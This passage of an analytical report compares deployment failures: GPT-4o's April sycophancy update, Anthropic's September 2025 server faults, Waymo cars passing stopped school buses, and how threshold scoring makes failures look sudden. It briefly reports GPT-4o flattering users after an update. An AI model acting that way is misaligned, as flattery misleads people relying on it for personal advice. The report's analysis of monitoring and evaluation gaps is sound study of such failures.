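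This is the clearest of the five cases in which an update made the model worse. The behaviour changed on a known date and improved when OpenAI restored the old version. But OpenAI has not published how often either version was sycophantic, so the size of the increase is unknown. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which suggests that the earlier version was also sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so exposure to this kind of error may have been growing long before April.

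OpenAI could settle most of this by running both versions of the model on stored conversations from before and after the update and asking trained raters to look for sycophancy. To find out which change was responsible, it would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it will block a release over a behaviour problem even if user trials look good.

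### Anthropic's three server faults

The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were in the software that ran its models, not in the models' weights. They were therefore not learned errors, and the case is evidence only about late detection. It is still useful because the servers kept returning answers, and a monitor that counts crashes does not detect poor ones.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
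|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25–26 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another |

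Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when the traffic change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but engineers did not immediately connect the rise to the change.

Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Stored inputs are useful for diagnosis only if someone is allowed to read them, so an operator with similar rules should keep its own test prompts running on the live servers.

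Two of the faults never reached other companies' cloud platforms. If Anthropic had repeatedly sent the same prompts through its own servers and through those platforms, a difference in quality would have pointed to the servers and ruled out the model. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and letting children on or off. In 2025 some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on.

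*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It had been harmless until a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car set off to clear the way.

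| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the new software release, which reached most cars in mid-September |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a fix early |
| November 5–17 | All affected cars receive the fix |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
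| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

#### Did the error grow?

The error seems to have grown. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. But Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025", three months before the new release. If even one of them happened before the release on August 20, some cars were passing buses for another reason. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency also thought earlier incidents were likely when it opened its evaluation.

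The cars' mileage also rose steeply. By June 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 3.2 million miles in Austin without a human driver, according to the trade site EVMagz. A year later Waymo put the total at 21.1 million. The cars drove about five and a half times as far in those twelve months as in all the time before. Austin's schools should have expected several times as many violations even if the software had not changed.

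Measurement also began late. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any problem. The school district found the violations only when the news from Atlanta prompted it to review its bus camera video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

All three causes were therefore probably at work, but the public figures are not enough to show how much each contributed. That would require the number of times the cars encountered a stopped school bus, broken down by software version. NHTSA requested this data from Waymo in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), including the number of encounters for every vehicle, the software version in each incident, and how Waymo first learned of the incident. An operator could use the letter as a checklist of what to log before anything goes wrong.

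#### Did the fix work?

Waymo wrote on November 5, 2025, that updates were in place, but the fix did not reach every car until November 17. In its November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin's school district complained that five of 19 violations by Waymo cars had happened after Waymo's statement, and took this as proof that the fix had failed. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not have the fix yet.

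Later violations are harder to explain away. By mid-January the district had counted 24, five more than eight weeks earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. About three of those weeks were probably school holidays. Before the fix, the average had been 1.5 violations a week. If nothing had improved, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations in five school weeks, so we can't tell from the count whether the fix helped.

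At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly on January 12 and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it. Correcting the prediction software could not have prevented this, because the remote assistant made the mistake.

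NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of incidents that happened after the fix. Most of the known incidents happened after November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the number of violations per school bus encounter would be better evidence, because citations depend on a camera or police officer catching the car, and few school buses run in summer.

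#### A rare failure behind a good average

Waymo reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The school bus violations do not affect this figure, because none of those traced to the software fault led to a collision. The violations were also rare. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and Austin was recording 1.5 violations a week.

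The risk looks different when measured per school bus encounter. Waymo's safety chief spoke of thousands of these encounters a week across the country. If there were 3,000 a week, the violations in Austin alone would amount to one for every 2,000 encounters nationwide. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 6,000 test encounters without a violation to show that the rate was lower than that. A general road test would include few school buses, so the company would have had to stage or simulate most of these encounters.

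An overall average can also hide worse results in one city. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' overall but higher in Austin. Austin accounted for only a small part of the mileage, so its crash rate is much less certain than the overall rate.

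Rare situations other than school buses have also caused trouble. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that the cars could enter closed motorway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Each situation is too rare to affect the average, but a growing fleet will encounter all of them more often.

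### The five cases compared

| Case | What went unobserved | Did the error grow? | What exposed it | What would have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Resale prices of homes not yet sold | Probably, but the quarterly totals cannot show how much | Re-estimating the value of a large stock of homes | Forecast errors by month of purchase |
| Epic's sepsis model | Patients with sepsis but no alert | Unknown, because nobody repeated the measurement | An independent study | A silent trial at each hospital |
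| GPT-4o | Flattery that users approved of | Yes, with the April update, by an unpublished amount | Release to all users | A test for sycophancy |
| Anthropic's servers | Poor answers that caused no crash | There was no learned error, but the faults multiplied and spread | A traffic change, then complaints | Constant tests on the live servers |
| Waymo | Illegal passes that nobody reviewed | Yes, by Waymo's account, though the earlier level is unclear | A case in Atlanta, then bus cameras | Violations per bus encounter, by software version |

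### Did the failures only look sudden?

A failure can look abrupt because of how people measure it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument about reports that language models suddenly acquire certain abilities, such as arithmetic, once they are large enough. It attributes many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring.

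Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets 11% of the answers right, and one that gets each token right 95% of the time gets 60%. A steady improvement in accuracy per token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the share of correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the arithmetic scores of models in the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

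The same thing can happen in reverse when a system gets worse. Suppose a company plans to earn a 5% margin on each home it resells, and its resale price forecasts are typically off by 2%. Suppose the forecasts then become too optimistic by one more percentage point every month.

| Month | Average overestimate | Average margin | Homes sold at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 2% |
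| 2 | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 31% |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 50% |

A manager who counts only the homes sold at a loss will see almost no problem for two months and a crisis by the fifth. The average margin would show the trend from the first month. Zillow's write-down may have seemed sudden partly for this reason, since companies write down their stock when they expect to sell it for less than it cost, and a shrinking profit doesn't trigger a write-down. Monthly margins by date of purchase would show whether the decline was actually sudden.

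The apparent size of a failure also depends on whether it is counted by request or by user. At Anthropic, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used its coding tool in that period had at least one message misrouted. The chance of having at least one misrouted message grows with the number of messages sent. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, a person who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of being affected. Anthropic's system tended to keep sending the same person to the same wrong server, so the errors were concentrated among fewer people than random misrouting would produce. The jump from 0.8% to 16% was in the share of all requests, so it would remain under a different scoring method.

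Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, and their result doesn't show that every jump is an illusion. GPT-4o's behaviour, for example, changed with a release on a known date. Some thresholds are also real, since one wrong digit in an account number is enough to stop a payment from reaching the right account. An operator should therefore plot the same errors using a measure with no threshold, such as the average size of the error, to see whether the jump remains.

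To check whether a failure only looks sudden because it was measured late, investigators can apply the new test to old cases. The first careful study of the sepsis model would have looked like bad news even if the model failed no more often in 2019 than before. If Austin's schools still have their bus video from the spring of 2025, they could look for Waymo cars that passed a stopped bus before the August release. The cars drove fewer miles then, so finding none would prove little, but a single clear case would show that the fault Waymo repaired was not the only one.
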